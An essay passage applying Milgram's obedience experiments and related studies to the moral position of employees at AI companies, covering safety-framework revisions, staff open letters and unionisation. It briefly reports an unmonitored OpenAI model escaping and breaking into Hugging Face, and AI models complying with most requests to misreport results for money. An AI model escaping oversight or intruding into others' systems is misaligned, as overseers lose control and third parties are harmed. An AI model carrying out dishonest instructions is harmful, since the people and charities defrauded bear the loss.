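OpenAI has changed its commitments several times. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. So how firmly OpenAI holds to its limits may depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

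In August 2026, just as it approached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company no longer thought a document written mostly in 2023 suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

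Luban's theory predicts that people will rewrite a rule when they are about to break it. But people also rewrite rules when they discover that the old ones were poor, and the escape of an unmonitored model was good evidence that these were, so it is more useful to look at what each revision requires. The August changes mostly added obligations. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, describes further measures that OpenAI published on 18 November, including training without an internet connection and a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These are real constraints on how to continue safely, but a promise to halt concerns whether to continue at all. Employees should notice if safety measures gradually replace promises to halt.

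*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal that developers should have to show their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds. Common rules would make companies less tempted to move a threshold because a competitor has crossed it. However, the proposal does not specify the thresholds, which are the part most likely to cause disagreement.

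### Where models differ from switches

Milgram's participants had seconds between shocks, while AI staff usually have weeks or months between models. The extra time gives staff less excuse for drifting into wrongdoing, but it does not remove the danger and may even increase it, because by the time a company proposes the next model, everyone is used to the last one.

Companies also hold formal reviews, which Milgram's laboratory lacked. An engineer who has not seen a model's test results can reasonably give weight to the judgment of people who have, and more weight if those reviewers sometimes say no. OpenAI's reviewers evidently did so in August 2026, at least for a few weeks, so an engineer whose project resumed under the new controls had some reason to think the system was working. She would have had much less reason if the company had reclassified the model and continued the project.

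Employees at an AI company do not hear a victim in the next room shouting to be let out. Packer's results suggest that this is a serious loss, because people most often stopped in response to a demand from the victim. Most of the people whom a future model might harm do not know that they are at risk. Hugging Face was an exception. It noticed and complained, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. But a company that waits for a victim to complain before stopping will sometimes stop too late.

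The comparison is weakest on whether any of the steps is wrong. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to give a screaming man 450 volts for a memory experiment, so we can be confident that a participant who came to accept it had misjudged. But informed people disagree about whether companies should build the next AI model. An employee who worries less after seeing several models released without disaster may have lowered her standards, or she may have learned something about the risk. If she once told a friend what would make her quit, and it has now happened, she should be able to say what she has learned since then that makes it acceptable.

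## What changes when colleagues refuse

Most of Milgram's participants faced the experimenter alone, with nobody to show them whether stopping would be reasonable. Employees usually have colleagues, and one version of the experiment suggests that colleagues can greatly affect whether someone obeys.

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes sessions with three teachers, two of them actors. One actor read out the word pairs, the other said whether each answer was right, and the participant worked the switches. At 150 volts, when the learner demanded to be let out, the first actor told the experimenter he would not go on and sat down elsewhere in the room. The second did the same at 210 volts. The experimenter then told the participant to continue alone. Only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the baseline version with spoken protests. The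 extra people in the room can't explain the drop, because 29 of 40 obeyed fully when two actors in a similar set-up urged the participant on.

Most of the men who refused later denied that the actors had been decisive. Four credited the actors, including one who said he had not thought of stopping until the other two gave him the idea. But 15 of 40 men stopped in the baseline version, where nobody else refused first. If the two groups were alike, about 21 of these 36 refusals depended on the actors, so many of the men must have been wrong about why they stopped.

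Milgram suggested several reasons for the effect. The actors gave the participant the idea of refusing and showed him that the experimenter would do nothing about it. They stayed in the room, so anyone who continued had to do it in front of two people who plainly thought it wrong. They also left him with the whole job, so he could no longer tell himself that three men were sharing it. Milgram never tested these reasons separately, and they have different implications for blame. If a participant learned from the actors that he could safely leave, people who never saw such an example have a partial excuse, because they lacked useful information. If he stopped because he didn't want to look callous, he had known enough to stop before the actors refused.

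### One refuser or two

Burger tried something similar in 2006 and found almost no effect. While the participant watched, an actor took the first turn as teacher and refused to go on at 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the participant to take over. Of 30 participants, 19 (63 per cent) were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 28 of the 40 (70 per cent) who had seen nobody refuse. Uzelac and Yang note that this was unexpected. With groups this small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 15, so Burger did not show that a refuser makes no difference. But even a fall of 30 points would be much smaller than the 52-point fall in Milgram's version.

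Asch's line-judging experiments seem to suggest the opposite. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, participants sided with the majority only about a quarter as often. Info Nexus' *The Crowd Effect* attributes this drop to the loss of unanimity, which takes only one dissenter.

Different sources of pressure probably explain much of the conflict between Asch's and Burger's results. In Asch's experiment the pressure came from the group's agreement, which one dissenter ended. In Burger's it came from an experimenter who was just as insistent after the refusal as before, so there was little reason to expect one ally to help equally in both.

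The number of refusers may matter too. In one version of the French game show, a production assistant ran in and called for the game to stop, but about three in four contestants still finished. In the Dutch experiment where participants harassed a job applicant, adding two rebellious colleagues cut full obedience from 22 of 24 participants (92 per cent) to about 16 per cent. Two refusers therefore greatly reduced obedience in two experiments, while one had less effect in two others. But the number of refusers may not fully explain this difference, because the production assistant was not a fellow contestant and Burger's refuser acted much earlier than Milgram's.

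The actor in Burger's experiment quit at 90 volts, when the learner had only grunted, and may just have seemed squeamish. Milgram's first actor quit when the learner demanded to be released. This was already the most common point for participants to refuse, so his example could lead those who already had doubts to do so. Burger's sessions ended at about the point where Milgram's first actor quit, so the two experiments barely overlap. Nobody seems to have varied the number of refusers and their timing separately, which would settle how much each matters.

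The refuser's continued presence is a less likely explanation, since Burger's refuser also stayed in the room. Asch tested the effect of an ally's presence in his own experiment. Participants' errors rose almost to their old level when their ally began siding with the majority, but rose less when the ally left the room on a pretext. If that carries over to work, a colleague who resigns over a project may still help those who stay, and probably more than one who objects in the first meeting and then goes along.

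### Whether peers were the strongest influence

Few participants reached 450 volts when their colleagues refused, but even fewer did when they could choose the shock themselves. By that measure, Milgram was wrong to think that colleagues' refusal undermined the experimenter's authority more effectively than any of his other variations.

| Other teachers | Orders to raise the shock | Went to 450 volts |
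|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 25 of 40 |
| Two urge the participant on | Yes | 29 of 40 |
| Two refuse | Yes | 4 of 40 |
| None | No, participant chooses | 1 of 40 |
| Two propose higher shocks | No, lowest proposal counts | 7 of 40 |

In the regression by Haslam and colleagues, the absence of orders also ranks first, dividing the odds of full obedience by about 16. Refusing peers rank second, dividing the odds by about 12. The gap between the two weights (2.79 and 2.49) is smaller than the standard error of either, so a repeat of the experiments could easily reverse the ranking.

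The comparison is also a little unfair to Milgram. Participants who could choose any switch defied nobody by choosing a low one, whereas the two actors helped people disobey an order that still stood. Among the versions in which a single experimenter stayed in the room and kept giving orders, the one with the two actors had the lowest rate of full obedience, although the rate in the version with friends and relatives (3 of 20) was too close to be sure of the ranking. So a narrower form of Milgram's claim holds, that refusing colleagues were about the best help he found for people under orders. Not giving the order worked at least as well. Managers can therefore prevent harmful compliance more easily than their staff can, which is a reason to put more of the blame on managers.

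The last row of the table comes from a lesser-known version in which three teachers, two of them actors, each proposed a shock level and the experimenter used the lowest. The actors always went first and always asked for a stronger shock, but the participant could prevent the increase by naming a lower level, and 33 of 40 participants did so at least once. A company that lets any one reviewer block a release gives its reviewers similar power, so they have a much weaker excuse for going along than employees who can only object.

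Peers were also far better at discouraging obedience than at encouraging it. When two actors urged the participant on, four more people obeyed than in the baseline, and when two refused, 21 fewer did. An employee therefore has a better case if she says that nobody else objected than if she says that her colleagues talked her into it, because peer encouragement looks fairly weak in Milgram's data, at least when added to an order.

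### Silence that looks like agreement

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when each member of a group privately disagrees with something but takes the others' silence for agreement. In 1987 the psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland gave students a deliberately incomprehensible article and told them they could ask for help if they had serious trouble with it, but nobody asked. Each student knew that embarrassment had kept him from asking, but assumed the others were silent because they understood the article.

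A tester whose manager wants a dangerous result left out of the safety report could easily misread her colleagues. Suppose she and two colleagues meet the manager, and all three are uneasy. Each keeps a neutral face while waiting to see what the others think, and leaves believing that two competent people saw no problem. The tester now has misleading evidence about what her peers would do, while Milgram's lone participant had none.

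The tester's excuse depends on how her colleagues' silence affected her. Macmillan's *How Others Influence Our Behavior* explains Asch's results by people's wish for approval, but adds that Asch always wondered whether the group had changed what some participants actually saw. If her colleagues' apparent calm persuaded the tester that the result was harmless, she made a factual mistake based on evidence that had some value, and she is less to blame. If she still thought the result was dangerous and kept quiet to avoid a scene, she can't claim to have been misled, and her own silence helped to mislead her two colleagues.

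Silence can also keep a whole workforce working when most employees would rather refuse. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act may decide what a whole group does. Applied to 100 employees, his argument starts with one who will refuse whatever the others do, one who will refuse once one other person has, one who needs two others, and so on up to ninety-nine. All 100 end up refusing. If the employee who needs one example is replaced by another who needs two, the first person refuses, nobody follows, and 99 people carry on working, even though opinion in the company has hardly changed.

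Milgram's figures roughly fit this picture. About 15 of 40 people would refuse alone, another 21 would refuse after seeing two others do so, and four would still comply. The excuse argument starts from the fact that most people comply, but in a group they may do so mainly because nobody else has refused first.

### Two protests that worked

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, a decision JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* credits to the protest. The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that prohibition in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

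In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 730 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back. The signers also wanted the board to resign, and they included Ilya Sutskever, one of its members (The Information, *OpenAI's PR Challenge*). Altman returned five days after his removal (Allwork.Space, 2023).

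This example is awkward for anyone who hopes that collective action will make AI companies more careful. The board existed partly to restrain management, and the staff overrode it. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. The letter shows that AI employees can defeat an authority within a week when nearly all of them are prepared to leave, but it does not suggest that they will use this power for safety.

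In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Such agreements stop the public from hearing about a problem and also make it harder for employees to learn that colleagues share their doubts.

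### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight, and the Pentagon was pressing it to give in. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and refuse the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The signers argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that its rival would yield, and that this could work only while employees at each company did not know what those at the other thought.

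This comes close to describing pluralistic ignorance, and the letter was a sensible remedy. The organisers verified every signature but let people keep their names private, so a nervous employee could add to the count without being publicly identified. Axios counted just over 200 signers on the evening of 26 February, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google separately wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

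The letter did not keep the companies united. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* recounts that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which two of its researchers publicly criticised. Google was still negotiating in April. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported a new letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 560 employees signed it, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signers warned that the company's AI could contribute to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance on classified projects without employees finding out.

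Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. On 5 May, DeepMind staff in Britain responded by asking the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Their demands included a right to abstain from projects that violated their personal moral standards, and some were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as the Gemini assistant, according to The Verge Today.

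After months of talks without progress, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, on 12 November to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes both sides. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company considers holiday pay and hours proper subjects for bargaining, but not the choice of projects. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had worked on the union drive, had resigned over DeepMind's military contracts and disclosed that her contract barred her for life from criticising the company. DeepMind is now considering changing those clauses. Liguori thinks the staff have great leverage because they are hard to replace, but she does not claim that a strike is near.

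OpenAI staff got a quicker result on a smaller matter. In May they pressed the company's head of global affairs about its links to Leading the Future, a political fund that had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. On 1 June the company publicly distanced itself from the fund. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal messages. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* casts doubt on whether the separation was complete, since one of the fund's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with a say in the fund.

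"Pacing the Frontier", the largest letter of the year, came out on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, which had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. According to Willison, the total later reached 1,324.

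The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that found 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another laboratory, telling readers of the list that the letter "helps establish common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too, so nobody can go on mistaking the others' silence for agreement.

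But common knowledge doesn't solve every such problem. If each engineer would refuse provided enough others did, it may be enough to show them that the others are willing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder case. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Companies in that position can fully understand one another's worries and still race. They need rules that somebody can verify and enforce, which was roughly the request in the July letter.

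The letter's effect is unclear. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause some training. Fortune (2026) describes these steps as partly a response to the concerns behind the letter, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face attack. Both companies were still developing more powerful models.

### Signing a letter and refusing to work

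Signing a statement does not change the signer's work. In Milgram's experiment, 36 of 40 participants stopped after two actors got up from the table. There is little reason to think that as many would have stopped if the actors had signed a note of concern and gone on reading out the word pairs.

Milgram noticed that many participants who obeyed were inwardly against what they were doing, and that some took comfort in feeling they had at least been "on the side of the angels". Signing a public letter that calls for the means to slow AI down can offer an engineer the same comfort, and may make it easier to carry on with work that speeds AI up.

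The July letter is an especially poor match for the refusing peers because so many of the people in charge signed it. It is more like the teachers and the experimenter jointly asking Yale to develop a safety limit for the generator, then resuming the session. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling". Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers, and he is probably right. A vague text that a chief executive can sign shows how many people are worried, but shows much less about what any of them would do.

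The protests that changed a major decision usually involved some form of refusal. Google employees resigned over Maven, and nearly all of OpenAI's threatened to leave. The letters of February and April 2026 contained no such threat, and Google signed its contract. These cases are few, and they differed in other ways. By 2026, military contracts were worth far more to Google than Maven had been. The dispute over the political fund also shows that companies sometimes give in to complaints alone when they lose little by doing so.

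Some people think worried employees should skip the letters, quit as Jacob Coxon did, and tell the press and governments why. The blogger Scott Alexander named this "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA, in a post opposing it. He supports an international pause. Failing that, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead of their rivals and use their lead to work on safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's plan amounts in practice to the plan of people who simply want their own side to win, because both tell the good people to build dangerous AI first. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

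Milgram's experiment with refusing peers gives Mowshowitz some support, because a refusal can free other people to refuse. But a lone resignation may do little, since one early refuser made no reliable difference in Burger's experiment. Leaving one at a time also has a drawback that neither experiment tested. Each departure removes a likely refuser from the company, and those who remain may be harder to persuade to refuse.

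### What a collective route does to the excuse

An employee who went along with harmful work can often say that refusing would have harmed her greatly and changed nothing. Both claims are weaker if employees can refuse together. A company that could easily dismiss one tester would struggle to dismiss a third of its researchers, and a joint refusal might stop a release. If her colleagues had already organised one and she knew about it, she can no longer say she was on her own. She is in the position of Milgram's participants who had seen two others refuse, nine in ten of whom managed to stop.

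An employee can reply that a way of objecting is useful only if it can work. More than 560 people signed the April letter, and Google made its deal within days. She also can't create a strike by herself. If she joins one with only five others, she may face the same consequences as if she had refused alone, without the protection of a larger group. The existence of a petition therefore doesn't show that she had a reasonable way to prevent the harm.

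That is a good reply to the charge that she failed to stop the project, but not to the charge that she did her own part of it. A tester who leaves a dangerous result out of a report has done something wrong whether or not anyone organises a protest, and signing a letter the same afternoon would not undo it. Collective action mainly makes it less risky for her to refuse, and the more it reduces that risk, the more it weakens her excuse. An anonymous open letter hardly weakens it, because it doesn't protect anyone who declines an assignment. A union agreement with a right to abstain, of the kind DeepMind's staff are seeking, would weaken it a lot.

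People who stayed silent are harder to judge. One argument for blaming them is based on pluralistic ignorance. Colleagues take silence as a sign of agreement, so someone who privately objects but says nothing makes it a little harder for everyone else to object. If a few open refusals can free a majority to refuse, then withholding one is a failure, even for a person who never did any of the harmful work herself.

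The argument works only for people who privately objected. About 96 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed the July letter when that count was made. Some of them must have disagreed with it, and others, like Soares, may have found it too weak. Some work in sales, or had contracts or visas that made them cautious. A missing signature is almost no evidence of which of these was true, so it would be unfair to treat the signers as innocent and everyone else as complicit.

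Silence also does much less damage in a company of ten thousand than in a meeting of three. One more name on a list of 1,324 would have changed nobody's mind. In the tester's meeting with her manager, any of the three people could have objected first, and a second objector would have doubled the number. Someone there who thought the result was dangerous and saw that her colleagues were waiting for a lead deserves some blame for saying nothing. The manager who called the meeting deserves more, as do executives who sign a public letter about the danger of moving too fast when they have the authority to slow their own company down. Those executives can argue that rivals would overtake them, but they cannot claim that they were waiting for someone senior to object.

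## From an hour in the laboratory to years of paid work

Milgram's participants had never met the experimenter, worked for him for under an hour, and kept their money whatever they did. An employee may have known her manager for years and need next month's salary, which seems to make refusing harder. But she can also think about an instruction overnight, look things up and ask people she trusts, which Milgram's participants could not do. Researchers can hardly threaten people with the loss of a real job, so there is little direct evidence, but several experiments have come closer to working life than Milgram's did.

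### Spoiling an applicant's test

Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986), in *Administrative Obedience*, set out to study a kind of violence more typical of modern life than electric shocks. In their experiment at Utrecht, in the Netherlands, 22 of 24 participants made every hostile remark on the experimenter's script to a job applicant taking a test. The applicant, who was really an actor, failed. The experimenter presented the remarks as part of a research project. The participants considered the orders unfair and did not enjoy the task.

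The Utrecht design removes one doubt about Milgram's. A participant at Yale could tell himself that the university would keep the learner safe. At Utrecht the harm was the failed test, which happened in front of the participant, so he couldn't assume that a hidden safeguard was preventing it (though he could still have guessed that the applicant was an actor). The Utrecht study is therefore better evidence that people will knowingly treat a stranger unfairly when an authority tells them to. Meeus and Raaijmakers also point out that their rate of obedience was higher than Milgram's, but the comparison isn't worth much because making a nasty remark is so much easier than giving a 450-volt shock.

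When the experimenter left the room, obedience fell about as much as it had at Yale. Employees may therefore find it easier to refuse a manager who works in another city than one who sits at the next desk, although employees, unlike the participants, will have to deal with their manager again.

*Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) reports a very different result from a similar task. Participants had to make increasingly hostile comments to another person each time he failed a trial, and only 30 per cent followed the orders throughout. The two experiments are 24 years apart and used different scripts, so nobody can say which difference mattered. The gap is a good reason not to quote the Utrecht figure as the rate at which office workers obey.

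### Comply, refuse or report

An employee can also report her manager to someone higher up, an option Milgram's participants did not have. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and the psychologist Paul Van Lange gave students a similar option in an experiment at the Free University in Amsterdam, published in 2012. An experimenter told the students about a planned study of sensory deprivation, which had made earlier volunteers panic. He asked them to write an enthusiastic message urging other students to take part, without mentioning the dangers. He then left them alone for a few minutes with a form for reporting the research to the university's ethics committee and a mailbox to put it in.

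Of 149 participants, 77 per cent wrote the message, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported the study. The researchers had already removed 11 suspicious people, so disbelief probably explains less here than in the Yale experiments.

Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of the tester whose manager wants a dangerous result left out of a safety report. The participants had no salary at stake, nobody threatened them, and they had time alone with a complaint form within reach. More than three-quarters still complied. However, knowing that there was an ethics committee may have reassured some of them. A student could reasonably think that the committee would stop the study if it was dangerous, so his message would hurt no one.

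The researchers found no significant differences in personality among those who complied, those who refused and those who reported the study. That fits situationism, but only about 14 people reported it, and a comparison with such a small group could miss quite large differences.

### Nurses and a doctor on the telephone

The most famous study of obedience at work took place on real hospital wards. In 1966 Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of the drug Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label, and said he would sign the form when he arrived. None of the nurses had met Dr Smith, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* recounts that 21 of the 22 set out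 to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

The nurses' explanations afterwards matter more for judging blame than the number who obeyed. About half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. So hardly any of them seem to have gone ahead believing they were endangering the patient. Some were careless and some were too trusting. These are ordinary faults, different from the conflicted obedience that made Milgram's results so disturbing.

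In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the study with three changes. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them, and they could consult their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are tiny, but a fall from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. Because all three changes were made at once, we can't tell which of them caused the fall.

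Later work suggests that colleagues and training are not enough by themselves. In a simulated resuscitation of a child, an actor playing a senior doctor ordered 48 hospital teams to give the wrong heart drug, and 24 followed the order. Simply Psychology considers this 2020 experiment, by Delaloye and colleagues, the most trustworthy evidence on whether clinicians follow wrong orders. Teams obeyed more often when their members were poor at challenging one another and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. In another simulation, 21 of 59 student respiratory therapists and paramedics never directly challenged a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube.

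Professionals are no better than anyone else at predicting their own resistance. Hofling's team described the telephone call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse. In Amsterdam, only 4 per cent of a separate group of 138 thought they would comply.

### Instructions from a stranger

All of these experiments had an authority figure, if only on the telephone. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured what people do when there is almost no pressure to follow an instruction. One group of participants wrote instructions telling someone else how to report ten die rolls, knowing that higher reports would earn them more money. Another 975 people received the instructions. They could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, and nobody would confront them if they reported the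 true rolls instead. In a second task, 869 people received instructions about declaring income, with the tax going to the Red Cross. The researchers deceived nobody, so the payments and the charity's losses were real.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people complied with 42 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls and 26 per cent of those to declare no income. Most people refused to cheat for a stranger even though refusing cost them a little. The excuse argument depends on compliance being common, and here it wasn't. This suggests that the authority explains a good part of the difference between these rates and the 77 per cent in Amsterdam, but the tasks differ in too many ways to establish that.

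AI systems received the same instructions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, complied with 93 per cent of the full-cheating requests on the die rolls and 61 per cent on the tax task. Three other models, all from 2024, also usually complied. Ending the request with a sentence that expressly forbade misreporting reduced this the most. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that an employee's refusal can now achieve less. A manager who wanted a false report used to need a person willing to write it, and some people would refuse. If software will write it, an employee who complies can more justifiably argue that her refusal would have stopped nothing, though she would still have no answer to the complaint that she wrote it herself.

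Köbis and colleagues also looked at the people giving instructions. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to spell out rules for a machine to follow, about 75 per cent were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose honesty. People seem much more willing to ask for dishonesty when they don't have to name it. The experiment did not test whether managers use vague targets with their staff in the same way, but most people who have worked in an office will find the idea plausible.

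Employees may never receive an order they could point to. *Obedience without orders* argues that psychologists should stop defining obedience by direct orders, because the implicit demands of a system can be enough. Its main example is one of Milgram's participants, who finished the experiment without being given a direct order. A single case shows only that this can happen, and when Milgram let participants choose the shock level, 39 of 40 stopped short of 450 volts. But those participants had no target to meet, whereas a team with a launch date usually knows what its managers want.

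### What changes between the laboratory and the job

Each difference between Milgram's laboratory and a job may affect how often people comply and how excusable their compliance is. It can change one without changing the other. For example, if employees with a month to think complied as often as participants with ten seconds, the employees would have less excuse, because they had a better chance to make the right decision. The last column of this table covers only the effect on compliance.

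| Feature | Milgram's participant | Employee | Evidence of an effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reflect | Seconds between shocks | Often days or weeks | Little; most complied in Amsterdam after minutes alone |
| People to consult | None | Colleagues, friends, lawyers | Mixed, from the nurse studies |
| Expertise | None | Often more than her manager | Suggestive, from the nurse studies |
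| Choice of role | Answered an advertisement | Applied, and can resign | Conjecture |
| Dependence on pay | None | Salary, shares, perhaps a visa | Mostly conjecture |
| Loyalty | To a man he had just met | To a team she has known for years | Indirect |
| Habit | Under an hour | Years | Indirect, from nurses' accounts |
| Harm | Audible in the next room | Remote and uncertain | Good for distance, weaker for uncertainty |
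| Division of tasks | Usually gave the shocks himself | Does one part of many | One of Milgram's versions |

An employee who has had a week to consider an instruction can't blame confusion or panic for following it, so time weakens her excuse whether or not it changes what she does. But she may not have the whole week to think. *Human errors and factors that influence patient safety* reports that when South African emergency-care workers were asked what causes mistakes, their answers included intimidation by senior medics and pressure from superiors to meet timelines. These are opinions about causes, from people who often have minutes rather than weeks, so they don't show how much a deadline raises compliance in an office.

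Consulting other people can make an employee more or less likely to object. The nurses in the 1977 study could ask a colleague and mostly refused. But a digest in The Psychologist of a 2012 employee survey by Marcia Miceli and colleagues describes the "chilling effect" on reporting when co-workers dismiss what someone thinks she has seen. The survey also linked reporting to strong evidence of wrongdoing and to a sense of having some leverage over the organisation. A person who asked three competent colleagues and was told each time that she was worrying about nothing has a better excuse than one who asked nobody, provided those colleagues were free to disagree.

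Expertise makes compliance harder to excuse, because an expert cannot say that she had no means of judging. Choosing the job matters less than it may seem, because an employee who took it to do good work did not choose what her employer later asked for instead. She could resign, which weakens her claim that she had no way out, but Milgram's volunteers could also leave, and they had much less to lose.

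The case for excusing employees more than participants rests mainly on pay. A participant who quit at 150 volts lost nothing, but an employee who refuses may lose her income, her health insurance or her right to stay in the country. Large losses like these matter in both morality and law, with or without experimental support. But the claim that employees actually comply because of them needs evidence, and the evidence is poor, partly because researchers can hardly ever observe the insiders who see wrongdoing and decide to keep quiet (Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr, 2016).

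The historical study *Nurses and subordination* provides some evidence about obedience in long employment. It examines the testimony of mental nurses who had given patients aversion therapy, a treatment that paired unpleasant stimuli with sexual desires that doctors then considered deviant. It argues that ambition cannot explain what most of these nurses did, since many stayed in junior posts for their whole careers and were not seeking promotion. This argument is persuasive, but it does not rule out fear of dismissal, because a nurse who never wants to be promoted may still need her wages.

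Loyalty probably keeps people obedient too. People who rank loyalty above fairness are less willing to report wrongdoing, though the nurses' predictions show that people don't always act as they expect to. Loyalty is also a limited excuse when it harms a third party, because colleagues can ask someone to put up with a great deal for the team but can't release her from what she owes to strangers.

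The nurses' interviews support the idea that habit lowers people's guard. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. After enough harmless calls, an order by telephone no longer looked like a warning sign. Standards wore down gradually, as they can through small steps. This reduces blame most for a newcomer who learned the habit from everyone around her, and less for the senior staff who let it become normal.

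Milgram's participants obeyed more when the learner was further away and when someone else pressed the switch, so employees probably also comply more when the harm is remote or the task is divided. Neither condition improves an employee's excuse unless it also keeps her from knowing something, as it can when she does one harmless-looking part of a project and honestly doesn't know what the project is for. Once she does know, she can still be less to blame if her part is small.

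### When deference is a reasonable rule of thumb

The nurses who trusted Dr Smith's dose suggest a different defence from the one based on how many people comply. Strudler and Warren (2001), in *Authority, heuristics, and the structure of excuses*, treat deference to authority as a heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that spares people from working everything out afresh. They ask when relying on it can excuse someone, first for Milgram's participants and then for managers in complex organisations. The reasoning can be put in four steps:

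1. Nobody can check every instruction, and following a competent, legitimate authority usually turns out better than relying on one's own guess.
2. So it is reasonable to follow such an authority as a general rule, unless there are signs that the rule is failing.
3. Someone who follows a reasonable rule, with no adequate sign that it is failing, is not to blame when it leads her wrong.
4. So an employee who deferred in those circumstances has an excuse, even if the act was wrong.

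This argument is much better than the one from common compliance, because its conclusion would hold even if she were the only person who deferred. It also explains why an excuse can stop being valid. Steps 2 to 4 apply only while there are no adequate warning signs, and at Yale such signs accumulated from 150 volts onwards.

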